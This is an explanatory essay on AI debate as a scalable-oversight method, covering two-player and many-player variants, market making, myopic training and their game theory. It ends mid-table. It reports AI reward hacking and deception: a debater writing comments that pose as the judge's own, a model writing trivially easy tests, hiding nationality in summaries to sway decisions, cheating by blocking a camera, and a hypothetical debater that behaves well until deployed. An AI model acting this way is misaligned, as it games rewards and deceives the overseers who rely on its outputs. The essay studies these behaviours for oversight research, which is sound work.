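# Extending AI debate from two debaters to many

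## Two-player debate and the reasons for having two players

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to give honest answers to questions that people cannot easily check. Two systems argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) because they were worried about supervision. Training by human feedback works as long as a person can tell whether an answer is good, but a system that knows more than its overseers can give wrong answers that look right. Debate helps the overseer because a second system of similar strength earns its reward by exposing what is wrong with the first one's answer.

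Most work on debate has used two debaters. The 2018 paper also sketched a version with many, and there are now several other ways to add more debaters. Understanding what extra debaters might contribute requires knowing what two can do.

### The rules

Both debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, a human or a model weaker than the debaters, reads the transcript (everything said in the debate, in order) and names one winner. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain equals the other side's loss. For example, the winner might receive +1 and the loser −1.

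Alice and Bob may defend any answer they like. Irving and colleagues chose not to assign sides so that neither debater would have the job of fooling the judge. The debates take place during training, and in ordinary use the system can give its answer without a debate. The hope is that many rounds of training against a critical opponent will have rewarded honesty enough to make it a habit. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues called empirical.

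### A debate about prime numbers

Suppose a judge has to decide how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The correct answer is 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The judge can add and can check whether one small number is prime, but has no time to check all twenty. Irving and colleagues described a protocol for counts of this kind. The example below follows it, using made-up numbers.

Alice says 9 and Bob says 8. Alice must split her total between two halves of the range, and Bob must challenge one half. Alice then splits that half the same way.

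| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 4 in 1–10, 5 in 11–20 | 11–20 |
| 11–20 | 5 | 3 in 11–15, 2 in 16–20 | 11–15 |
| 11–15 | 3 | 1 in 11–12, 2 in 13–15 | 13–15 |
| 13–15 | 2 | 1 in 13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 in 14, 1 in 15 | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins after the judge has checked five additions and one number.

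Alice could not win after saying 9. The counts she gives for the two halves must add up to her total, or the judge will see the faulty sum. A false total therefore forces a false count into at least one half, and then into a half of that half. She can choose where to put the error, but it must end up in a single number. If she had said 8, she could have answered every challenge with a true count, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement. Doubling the range adds only one challenge, so a debate about the primes up to 2⁴⁰, a little over a trillion, needs about 40 challenges.

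### Why one line of argument can be enough

The full argument that the answer is 8 is a tree of claims, with the total at the top and twenty single numbers at the bottom. The judge saw only one path through the tree and can leave the other nineteen numbers unchecked because Bob didn't challenge them. Bob wanted to win and could attack any claim, so he probably couldn't refute the ones he passed over. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, yet a single game between two strong players is evidence about which moves were good.

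The same narrowing can happen in ordinary language. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short public account of the method, gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debaters pursue this one dispute, without listing beaches or average temperatures, until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

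This works only if Bob can find the error. If he had challenged the range 1–10, where Alice's count of 4 was correct, she would have won with a false total. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports this problem in debates between people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, on physics puzzles that confuse most readers. A dishonest debater could build an argument so large that the honest debater knew it contained a flaw but could not locate it, and the rules treated an argument as correct if nobody could find its flaw. A more basic problem in free-form debates was that the dishonest debater dodged questions and repeated their most persuasive point, so the dispute never narrowed. The group responded with rules that require each round to focus on one claim from the previous round.

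Stating the answer first also matters, as the one experiment in the 2018 paper showed. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. Given six random pixels instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The honest program won 88.9% of the games when the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the dishonest program could change its answer during the game.

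### What the PSPACE result says

To work out how hard a question a debate could settle if everyone played perfectly, Irving and colleagues used an analogy from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

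- On its own, H can answer the questions q in the class called P.
- If Alice may supply a statement x for H to check, the answer is yes when some x makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x). This gives the larger class NP.
- If Bob may reply with y, Alice needs an x that survives every possible reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). This goes a step further again.

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. This theorem follows from a textbook result that converts every PSPACE problem into a formula of this alternating kind. The formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy. Problems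 in PSPACE include counting the primes up to a very large number and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns.

This theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play optimally. No real debate meets those conditions, and the three authors offered the result as an analogy. It still suggests that a judge may be able to supervise work on problems the judge could not solve alone.

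The judge also doesn't have to read much. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for problems debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only about log n bits, where n is the length of the input. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation with 2²⁰ (roughly a million) elementary operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and 3 to check it. This result depends more on the assumption that the judge makes no errors, since one misread bit can reverse the verdict.

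### Why two players, and why zero-sum

Debate makes one debater lose whenever the other wins, even if both have been honest. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters in that case and found that it made things worse. The judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the judge would be rewarding the appearance of it, which two debaters could achieve by agreeing on the same lie. In the primes question, suppose that both debaters get 1 point if their answers match and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on 8 and agreeing on 9 are then both stable. If the judge finds the case for 9 more pleasing and gives extra points for it, both debaters score more by lying. Under a zero-sum reward, whatever Alice gains by going along with Bob's lie, Bob loses, so they can't both benefit from it, and Alice does better by exposing it.

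"Stable" here means that the two strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. For example, suppose Alice has already given a false total and must hide the error in the lower or upper half of the range, and Bob must guess which half. The table gives Alice's payoff, and Bob's is the negative of it.

| | Bob challenges the lower half | Bob challenges the upper half |
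|---|---|---|
| **Alice hides the error in the lower half** | −1 | +1 |
| **Alice hides the error in the upper half** | +1 | −1 |

These are the payoffs of Matching Pennies, a standard classroom game that appears with the same numbers in *MA3662 Lecture 7*. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one player could always do better by switching. In equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal chances, and each averages a payoff of 0. If Bob challenged the lower half 60% of the time, Alice would always use the upper half and average +0.2. If Alice can also give a true total and the judge is reliable, telling the truth wins whichever half Bob attacks, so she has no reason to lie even to an opponent who is only guessing.

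John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, and that all its equilibria give each player the same expected payoff. To see why the payoffs must match, suppose one equilibrium gave Alice 0 and another gave her 0.5. In the first, Bob's strategy holds Alice to 0 or less whatever she does, since otherwise she would switch. Bob could do better in the second by using that same strategy, so the second cannot be an equilibrium. When two debaters are trained against each other, then, their expected payoffs do not depend on which equilibrium the training finds, though whether the winning answers are true still depends on the judge. With three or more players, payoffs can differ between equilibria, since two players may gain by combining against a third, and equilibria are also harder to find.

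In theory, two debaters have nothing to gain from a deal, even if they remember earlier debates. They could take turns going easy on each other, but Irving and colleagues note that a player in a repeated zero-sum game does at least as well by treating each round separately.

The last reason for having two players is practical. Self-play, which trains a model by having it play against copies of itself, had produced superhuman programs for Go and chess, both two-player zero-sum games. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so the task never becomes too hard or too easy to learn from, and using one model for both roles keeps the sides about equal in strength. There was no proof that self-play would reach an equilibrium. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) describes a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to catch lies, and then lose to a liar.

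In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge (RLAIF is training in which an AI system supplies the rewards). Alice solved each problem and Bob criticised her solution. Alice's reward was r, the fraction of the judge's votes she won, and Bob's was 1 − r. Because the total is fixed, the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, for instance by writing comments that posed as the judge's own, and her accuracy fell as her reward rose. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him, and with him it stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling.

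In that study, one version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but after training he attacked everything because attacking was rewarded. When Bob had no word limit, he won almost every debate with long critiques that impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens unless the rules restrain the players. A zero-sum reward deals with collusion but doesn't make a gullible judge harder to fool.

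### What "more debaters" can mean

Much of the literature on "multi-agent debate" studies methods other than AI debate with a judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) gave several copies of a language model the same question, then had each read the others' answers and revise its own over a few rounds. The copies usually came to agree, and when they did not, the majority answer was used. The method had no judge or reward and did not train the models. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67.0% to 81.8%, compared with 75.0% for a majority vote without debate.

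Discussion did less well in later tests. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. One copy alone averaged 72.1%, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and a vote without discussion 76.9%. The paper also gave a mathematical model in which a copy's expected confidence in the right answer stays the same from round to round, because the copies are as likely to move one another away from that answer as towards it. These results are not evidence for or against debate as a training game, where a debater is rewarded for finding the other's mistake.

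Debate can also be used without training on the result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge mark answers right or wrong. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. These results are useful to know before starting a training run, but they cannot show what the debaters would learn to do once they were rewarded for winning.

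Within debate proper, there are three quite different ways to have more than two debaters, and the primes question can show each of them.

In the many-player version in the 2018 paper, a new pair may speak at every step. One Alice and one Bob dispute the total of 9, a second pair takes over for the range 11–20, and so on for each smaller range. The judge decides the winner of each pair separately.

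Extra debaters may instead join the existing sides, as partners or as separate copies. Barnes and colleagues let Bob question a copy of Alice that has not seen the later part of the debate and so cannot adjust her story to fit it. People can play a similar game in two teams of two. In theory, this change expands the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

Or there may be a debater for each answer, with one defending 7, another 8 and a third 9. Sornwanee (2026) studies a game of this sort in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*. Any number of debaters commit to answers one after another, each seeing the earlier ones. If they disagree, each then argues for its own answer over several rounds, and the judge must choose one of the proposed answers. If several debaters proposed the winning answer, the judge picks one of them at random to receive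 the reward.

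## A new pair of debaters at every step

Irving and colleagues described the many-player version of debate in three short paragraphs near the end of their 2018 paper. In two-player debate, a single Alice speaks at every step and is bound by her earlier statements. In the many-player version, Alice₀ speaks once, then Alice₁, then Alice₂, and each competes only with the Bob who speaks at the same step. We can call this pair-per-step debate.

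### The rules and the rewards

The debate runs as follows.

1. The debaters and the judge see the question.
2. At step 0, Alice₀ and Bob₀ each make one short statement, a₀ and b₀.
3. At each later step i, two debaters who have not yet spoken, Aliceᵢ and Bobᵢ, add the statements aᵢ and bᵢ.
4. The judge sees all the pairs of statements and decides who won each pair.

A debate of ten steps therefore has twenty debaters and ten verdicts. One model could play all twenty parts. The parts count as separate debaters because each has its own reward.

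The paper does not specify what the debaters can see. Presumably Aliceᵢ and Bobᵢ know everything said at earlier steps, as the paper assumes when it considers letting two players speak at the same time.

The paper also gives the rewards only in words. To put them in symbols, let τ be the whole transcript, and let vᵢ(τ) be the judge's verdict on pair i, which is +1 if Aliceᵢ won and −1 if Bobᵢ won. Then:

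- reward of Aliceᵢ = vᵢ(τ)
- reward of Bobᵢ = −vᵢ(τ)

Each debater has its own reward, and the two rewards in every pair add up to zero, whatever the other debaters say. The alternative is a shared reward, where the judge gives a single verdict V(τ) on the whole debate, every Alice receives V(τ) and every Bob receives −V(τ). The Alices then act as a team because they all receive the same reward, which is how pair-per-step debate can imitate two-player debate.

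The verdict vᵢ depends on the whole of τ because a later statement may show that aᵢ was false. For example, Alice₃ can lose because of something Bob₆ says. So although each pair is zero-sum, the debate as a whole is not a two-player zero-sum game. Bob₇ might win his pair by confirming what Alice₂ said, which would help them both. Von Neumann's guarantee that all equilibria have the same payoffs therefore does not apply.

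### Freedom to correct an earlier mistake

According to Irving and colleagues, the advantage of the scheme is that Alice₇ has no motive to defend a lie or an honest mistake by Alice₂. In ordinary debate, Alice has a motive to defend her earlier statements because a single verdict covers everything she said. The rules of two-player debate even require the judge to punish a change of mind. In the holiday example, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If Alice then answers "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, even if Hawaii is the best place to go. With a new pair at each step, Alice₀ can lose for saying Alaska while Alice₁ wins for saying Hawaii.

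The debate about the primes up to 20 shows the same thing. The true count is 8, with 4 primes up to 10 and 4 more between 10 and 20. In this made-up replay, some of the debaters make mistakes.

| Step | Alice's statement | Bob's statement | Winner of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | There are 9 primes up to 20. | There are 8. | Bob₀ |
| 1 | There are 4 in 1–10 and 4 in 11–20. | There are 4 in 1–10 and 5 in 11–20. | Alice₁ |
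| 2 | 11–15 contains three: 11, 13 and 15. | 15 is 3 times 5, so 11–15 contains two. | Bob₂ |

Alice₁ scores even though she contradicts Alice₀, and Bob₁ loses after giving up Bob₀'s correct total. "Alice" and "Bob" are only labels for the two seats at each step, so no debater has a reason to defend an earlier one with the same name. If each team had shared a score, Alice₁'s team would already have been committed to 9, and her best option would have been to say 4 and 5 and hope the Bobs missed the error.

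A new pair also starts level. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind has reason to start a large, risky fight, since losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A debater who is behind may likewise try a misleading claim that has a small chance of working. Alice₂ does not inherit a deficit from Alice₀ and Alice₁, so if she has her own score, she should have no such reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues do not draw this connection, and they suggest a different remedy, which is to let the judge award any score between −1 and 1.

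### Who refutes Alice₀?

In the replay, Bob₀ won because the later debaters happened to discuss the right range, which he could not make them do. In the two-player debate, Bob traced the false total to a single number because his reward depended on it. With new debaters at each step, Bob₀ makes only one statement, and Bob₁ can win or lose in his own pair whether or not anyone exposes Alice₀.

Suppose Alice₁ and Bob₁ both say that there are 4 primes up to 10. This is true, the judge can check it, and neither debater can lose by saying it. But it doesn't show that the answer of 9 is wrong, because the error lies above 10. If the following pairs do the same, the judge will end the debate with several true statements but still not know whether to believe Alice₀ or Bob₀.

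Some invented numbers show when this would make lying worthwhile. Let p be the chance that later pairs settle the true total, in which case Alice₀ gets −1 for saying 9. If they don't settle it, let the judge find 9 the more plausible number and side with her 80% of the time, so that she averages +0.6. Her expected reward for saying 9 is

−p + 0.6 × (1 − p),

which is above zero whenever p is less than 0.375. By saying 8 along with Bob₀ she would average zero. So she gains from the false total unless the later debaters expose it at least three times in eight. A two-player Bob can raise p by his own efforts, and Bob₀ cannot.

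The judge can restore the motive by treating a refutation of an earlier statement as useful. Alice₁ and Bob₁ would then both have a reason to challenge the 9, so there would be two possible critics instead of the one in ordinary debate. But the judge would have to recognise a good refutation in the middle of an argument, and Irving and colleagues expected that to be harder than judging a complete debate.

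### Choices the paper leaves open

Someone building a pair-per-step debate has to decide several things that the 2018 paper does not settle.

One question is whether the two members of a pair speak together or in turn. If they speak together, Bob₀ must say 8 before he has heard 9, and no debater can answer its own opponent. If Bob₀ speaks second, he can reply at once that 11–20 contains only 11, 13, 17 and 19. That would be enough here, though no short statement could do the same for the primes up to 2⁴⁰. But Bob then has the last word in every pair. For two players, Irving and colleagues say that simultaneous turns make the game symmetric but perhaps noisier and harder to learn. They also suggest holding two debates with the order reversed, or giving one side extra points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5. Either could be applied to a pair.

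The meaning of "useful" is also open. The paper's sample instruction for a whole debate is to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing." At step 1 of the primes debate, "there are 4 primes up to 10" is true and relevant, while "9 is too high, because 11–20 contains only 4" corrects a mistake. Whether Alice₀ risks losing depends on which of these the judge prefers. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) gives a more detailed standard for discussions between language models. An AI judge gives each reply three marks from 1 to 10, one for finding the exact error in a particular argument and explaining its effect, one for relying on evidence instead of following the majority, and one for adding something new. The judge is told to keep these marks separate from whether the answer is correct, so a reply could score well while supporting the wrong answer.

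The paper has the judge see "all pairs", which suggests that the judge rules at the end, when the judge knows most. The judge could instead rule on each pair as soon as that pair has spoken. Alice₀ would then gain nothing from steering the later debaters, but the judge would have to rule on 9 against 8 before anyone had looked at the number 15.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) defines a statement as useful if it changes what the judge is expected to conclude. It replaces the debaters with two models. The market maker, M, predicts what a human will answer after hearing all the arguments. The trader, Adv, produces an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible. M then makes a new prediction, and the two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. Only M is used after training.

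The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the answer is yes. Someone with an argument that will raise the probability of yes to 80% can buy shares, present the argument, and then hold shares worth 80 cents each. If the price doesn't change even though anyone could profit by moving it, probably no remaining argument would move it.

Each step has its own reward, as in pair-per-step debate. If M's prediction is pₜ before Adv's argument and pₜ₊₁ after it, Adv's reward is essentially the distance between them, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|. M's loss for the step depends on how far its prediction was from the human's final answer. A trader who speaks later earns a reward for overturning an earlier argument, so if Alice₀ said 9, someone would look for the mistake, even though there is no Bob to beat at each step. A misleading argument earns as much as a sound one that moves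 the prediction equally far, at least until another argument undoes it.

Hubinger also saw an advantage on questions with many possible answers. Debate explores the best arguments for two of those answers, while a trader can bring up any answer that might persuade the human.

A commenter on the post objected that market making asks too much of the human. The human has to reach the right answer from the arguments shown, whereas a debate judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better. The commenter's example was adding up N numbers when each argument may refer to only two of them. Debate needs a number of statements proportional to log N, by the same halving as in the primes debate, but market making needs a number proportional to N because the human has no reason to believe Adv about the sum of half the list. For a million numbers, debate would take about 20 challenges and market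 making something like a million arguments.

Adv could get around this by citing M's predictions for the two halves, so that the human only has to add them. If M is right about lists of one number, it can then become right about lists of two, then four, and so on. But the human would be trusting predictions nobody has checked, and outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is simpler. Wrong predictions could then support each other, as when M predicts that 2 + 5 is 8 because 8 − 5 is 2, and that 8 − 5 is 2 because 2 + 5 is 8.

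The objection seems to apply to pair-per-step debate too, which the commenter did not discuss. In two-player debate, the judge can treat an unchallenged claim as probably true, because Bob would have gained by refuting it. If Bob₃ gains nothing by refuting Alice₀, his silence about her claim is no evidence that it was right. The judge would then have to reward refutations or check far more of the argument directly.

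In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried market making with language models but did not train them. They used the same model as market maker and trader, and stopped after ten predictions or once the last three were within 0.2 of one another. They then compared the market maker's first and last answers on five sets of questions covering common misconceptions, everyday reasoning and moral judgments. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by between 11% and 18% on every set, while GPT-OSS-20B lost accuracy on four of the five. These results suggest that a model can often improve its answers by reconsidering them under pressure. They do not test market making's incentives, because no trader learned from its reward and the market maker took the place of the human whose opinion it was supposed to predict.

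### Training a model on the current step only

Market making works only if Adv cares about nothing beyond the current step, a property researchers call myopia. Hubinger took the problem from Katja Grace's older idea of paying a liar each time the liar's information changes your mind. Paul Christiano had rejected that idea because a liar who thinks ahead would release the information in many small pieces to earn more.

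If the reward instead equals the size of each shift, moving a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4, whether the trader does it in one step or in two steps of 0.2. The trader can earn more by making the prediction swing. If it holds back its decisive point and moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, down to 0.4 and then up to 0.9, it earns 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.2. A myopic trader would give its strongest argument straight away.

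Hubinger saw this requirement as an advantage. Two-player debate also needs a kind of myopia, since a debater that cared about more than the current debate might behave well throughout training to get deployed, and then stop. This is difficult to check because a debater in an ordinary debate has to plan several turns ahead, so an inspector would have to find out whether the planning stops at the end of the debate. If each model should plan no further than its current statement, the inspector only has to find out whether it is planning ahead at all. Hubinger thought this would be considerably easier, but offered no test of it.

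The same issue arises in pair-per-step debate when one model plays every Alice. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with all the rewards that come after it. The model speaking as Alice₂ would then learn to maximise v₂ + v₃ + v₄ and so on, and the Alices would again have a common interest. To keep the scores separate, the training has to credit each statement only with its own verdict.

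Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested training of this kind, though not on debates. In one of their tasks, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, with a reward at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to make the second step easy by writing tests that were correct but so simple that almost any program would pass. When each step learned only from its own reward, the model did not learn this trick, and its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. This did not require the overseer to notice the trick. A debater might similarly make a statement to give a later copy of itself an easy win.

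Training on the current step does not prevent cheating within that step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised the test cases and printed the expected results. In a debate, Alice₂ could still win with one persuasive falsehood. Farquhar and colleagues also expect some loss of ability, because the model won't learn good long-term plans that its overseer does not understand. Their example is a famous move by AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert Go players at the time.

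Another of their experiments bears on when the judge should give the verdicts. A model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and training each step separately stopped this. The researchers then rewarded each summary according to how well a fixed copy of the model decided on the loan after reading it. Although the model was still learning from one step at a time, the hidden signals came back, because it had learned to influence the copy's decisions.

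A verdict at the end of a debate resembles this last arrangement, because Alice₀'s reward depends on how later speakers respond to her statement, so she may learn to say things that mislead them. The comparison is imperfect, since half of the later speakers in a debate compete with the other half, while a fixed copy has no reason to resist. A late verdict can use the refutations that come after a statement, but it also rewards a debater for influencing the later speakers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend asking the overseer in advance whether a step looks good, without showing how it turned out.

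How well this works depends on the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced a perfect overseer with a learned one in a small simulated world, where a program had to push one box into a hole and could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Under ordinary training, the program cheated 91.5% of the time. It never cheated with either the perfect overseer or the best learned one, but it did the task properly 99.9% of the time with the perfect overseer and only 11.9% with the learned one. The runs were very short, at most about 3,000 training steps compared with roughly a million in the original work, so the program may not have had time to learn.

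### Later work that rewards statements separately

Several later projects reward individual rounds or replies, but they differ from the 2018 scheme in who gets the reward or where it comes from. The most similar is the two-player debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. For example, Bob might give a claim 0.9 and Alice might call that too high. If a human finds the claim false, Alice gains 0.9 and Bob loses 0.9. If the human finds it true, Alice loses 0.1 and Bob gains 0.1.

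The human judges only the last round. In earlier rounds, the reward depends on whether Bob's new probabilities agree with his previous ones. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, and each player's total reward is the sum over all rounds. This lets an honest Alice lose a little to a Bob who lies consistently and win back more at the end. If each round had its own Alice, the early ones could not recover their losses. Larger stakes in later rounds would not help them either, because multiplying a debater's reward by a constant does not change what that debater should do.

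Other projects reward individual contributions by comparing them with a known correct answer. In *MADA-RL* (2026), several models answer a question, and a critic reads their answers before giving its own. Apart from a term for length, the critic's training signal is twice the difference between its own accuracy and the average accuracy of the first answers. A critic that is right when only a quarter of the first answers were right gets 1.5, and one that is right when three quarters were right gets 0.5. This rewards the critic for improving on earlier answers, and the judge of a pair-per-step debate would need to reward the same kind of improvement to get Alice₀ refuted.

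*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) applies a similar idea to deciding which models should hear from which. Letting a message through earns a reward if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and an equal penalty if it does the reverse. Both amounts are larger in later rounds. In *ACC-Collab* (2024), an actor and a critic work together, and the reward for a response is the average accuracy across several continuations of the discussion from that response. The reward therefore depends on how later speakers react, as in the loan experiment where the hidden signals returned. All three methods rely on known answers, which makes it harder to earn rewards by misleading anyone but limits the methods to questions that someone has already solved.

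Where the reward does come from a judge, it has usually covered the whole debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, both debaters' rewards came from the average of eight independent votes on each finished debate. The parts of the reward tied to particular turns concerned only form, such as a penalty for critiques over the word limit. In the debates between people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge gave a probability for each answer as the debate went on. The debaters could see these probabilities, but their scores depended only on the final ones. The full record of probabilities would have been enough to score every turn by how far it moved the judge, as market making does.

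## Which kinds of debate can simulate which

One kind of debate can simulate another if a designer can set its rules and rewards so that the debaters make the same statements and get the same results as in the other. Irving and colleagues addressed this question in one sentence, writing that pair-per-step debate can simulate any two-player debate, but that they knew of no natural way for two players to simulate the general many-player version. They did not prove the first claim or explain what would count as natural.

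Giving debaters separate scores leaves them free to correct earlier mistakes, while two-player zero-sum games have a better record in self-play. If two-player debates could simulate debates with many players, a designer might get both advantages.

### Many debaters can do the work of two

A ten-step debate between two players, Alice and Bob, becomes a debate between two teams if a new Alice and a new Bob take over at each step and each team shares a score based on one verdict on the whole debate. Irving and colleagues proposed this shared score without a proof, but one follows from standard game theory.

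All ten Alices want the same thing, so ten debaters who choose one statement each can do as well as one debater who chooses all ten, provided that each gives her best reply after every history. A history is everything said up to some point, and the condition applies even to histories that no sensible debater would have produced.

We can find such replies by working backward from the last speaker. For each possible history of the debate, she picks the statement that gives her the best score. The speaker before her knows how she would answer each possible statement and chooses accordingly, and so on back to the first speaker. Game theorists call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

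Suppose the single Alice tries to beat this plan by changing her statements at steps 2, 5 and 8. She follows the plan after step 8, so Alice₈ could have made that last change alone. But Alice₈'s planned statement is the best reply to any history, including one with the changes at steps 2 and 5, so Alice can drop the change at step 8 without doing worse. The change at step 5 is then the last one, and she can drop it for the same reason, followed by the change at step 2. The same reasoning applies to any other set of changes, so none can beat the plan.

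The same argument applies to Bob, so the plan is an equilibrium of the two-player debate. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected score, so the twenty debaters can expect the same score as two would.

### Teams that get stuck

An ordinary equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one debater's strategy at a time, which is too weak a condition when debaters share a score. Suppose Alice₀ and Alice₁ make one statement each, the Bobs have nothing useful to say, and each Alice receives the following score.

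| | Alice₁ is honest | Alice₁ lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice₀ is honest** | 1 | 0 |
| **Alice₀ lies** | 0 | 0.5 |

An average score of 0.5 means winning three debates out of four. A single Alice would be honest twice and earn 1. If Alice₁ plans to lie whatever Alice₀ says, Alice₀ can earn 0.5 by lying or 0 by being honest, so she lies. Neither can gain by changing alone, so both keep lying and earn 0.5.

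If Alice₀ were honest, Alice₁'s plan would earn Alice₁ 0 when she could have had 1. But Alice₀ is never honest, so this flaw doesn't lower Alice₁'s payoff. Backward induction removes the flaw, because Alice₁ would then answer honesty with honesty and a lie with a lie. Alice₀ would therefore earn 1 by being honest and 0.5 by lying.

Game theorists studied this problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. Harold Kuhn and Reinhard Selten studied games in which a separate agent handles each decision and receives the whole payoff of the player it acts for. Etessami (2014) points out in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* that the divided game need not have the same equilibria as the original, even in some one-player games. This is because, as in the example, replies that are each best on their own can together make a poor plan if play never reaches some of the decisions.

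Selten's remedy was to make every player choose every possible move with at least a small probability, so that every history sometimes occurs. He proved that if each move in a player's plan is then a best reply on its own, the whole plan is also a best reply. If Alice₀ is honest by accident in 1% of debates, Alice₁ loses an average of 0.01 by lying in those debates. Once Alice₁ stops lying in them, Alice₀ does better by always being honest.

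This suggests that, as a precaution, debaters trained with a shared score should sometimes say things they would not normally choose, so that later debaters learn how to respond. Because debaters cannot try every possible sentence, a designer might also start some practice debates in the middle, with an honest opening already written.

In at least one setting, the more demanding kind of equilibrium is, surprisingly, easier to check. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025) studied many-player games with a fixed number of steps, where each player tries to reach some goal. They proved that checking for the more demanding kind, which requires best replies after every history, is in PSPACE. Checking for an ordinary equilibrium is EXP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Their method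 for the first check splits into parts that can run in parallel, while the second involves steps that must run in sequence. However, the strategies they check are small machines with a known design, unlike a trained language model.

Splitting Alice up can also lose information that a single Alice would have remembered, such as the follow-up she had in mind when she chose her opening. In theory, this loss makes no difference as long as the whole transcript is visible, because anything a single Alice could achieve by picking a complete plan at random, she could also achieve by picking at random at each step. In practice, Alice₇ may be unable to work out what Alice₂ was leading up to. For two-player debate, Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's earlier activations, the internal numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Members of a team could share their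 activations in the same way.

### Pairs can represent any many-player game

Pair-per-step debate can represent any many-player game, even though the scores in each pair must cancel. Each player in the original game gets a partner who receives the negative of that player's score. The 2018 paper does not make this argument, which is a small variation on a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944. They turned games with any number of players into zero-sum games by adding one player who receives the negative of everyone else's total.

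Aliceᵢ takes the place of player i, with the same possible statements and the same score. Bobᵢ receives the negative of that score, and the judge ignores anything he says. If a player in the original game speaks several times, several Alices take that player's turns and all receive its score, as in the previous construction. If the judge can only name winners, the rules can still give Aliceᵢ an average score of s, between −1 and 1, by letting her win with probability (1 + s)/2.

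Since nothing Bobᵢ says has any effect, nobody needs to plan around him. Each Alice faces the same choices and scores as before, so the same replies are best.

*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) gives an example of a game that is neither zero-sum nor a team effort. A client wants to know whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The client asks one expert for an answer and a second expert to check any colouring the first one offers.

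| What happens | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
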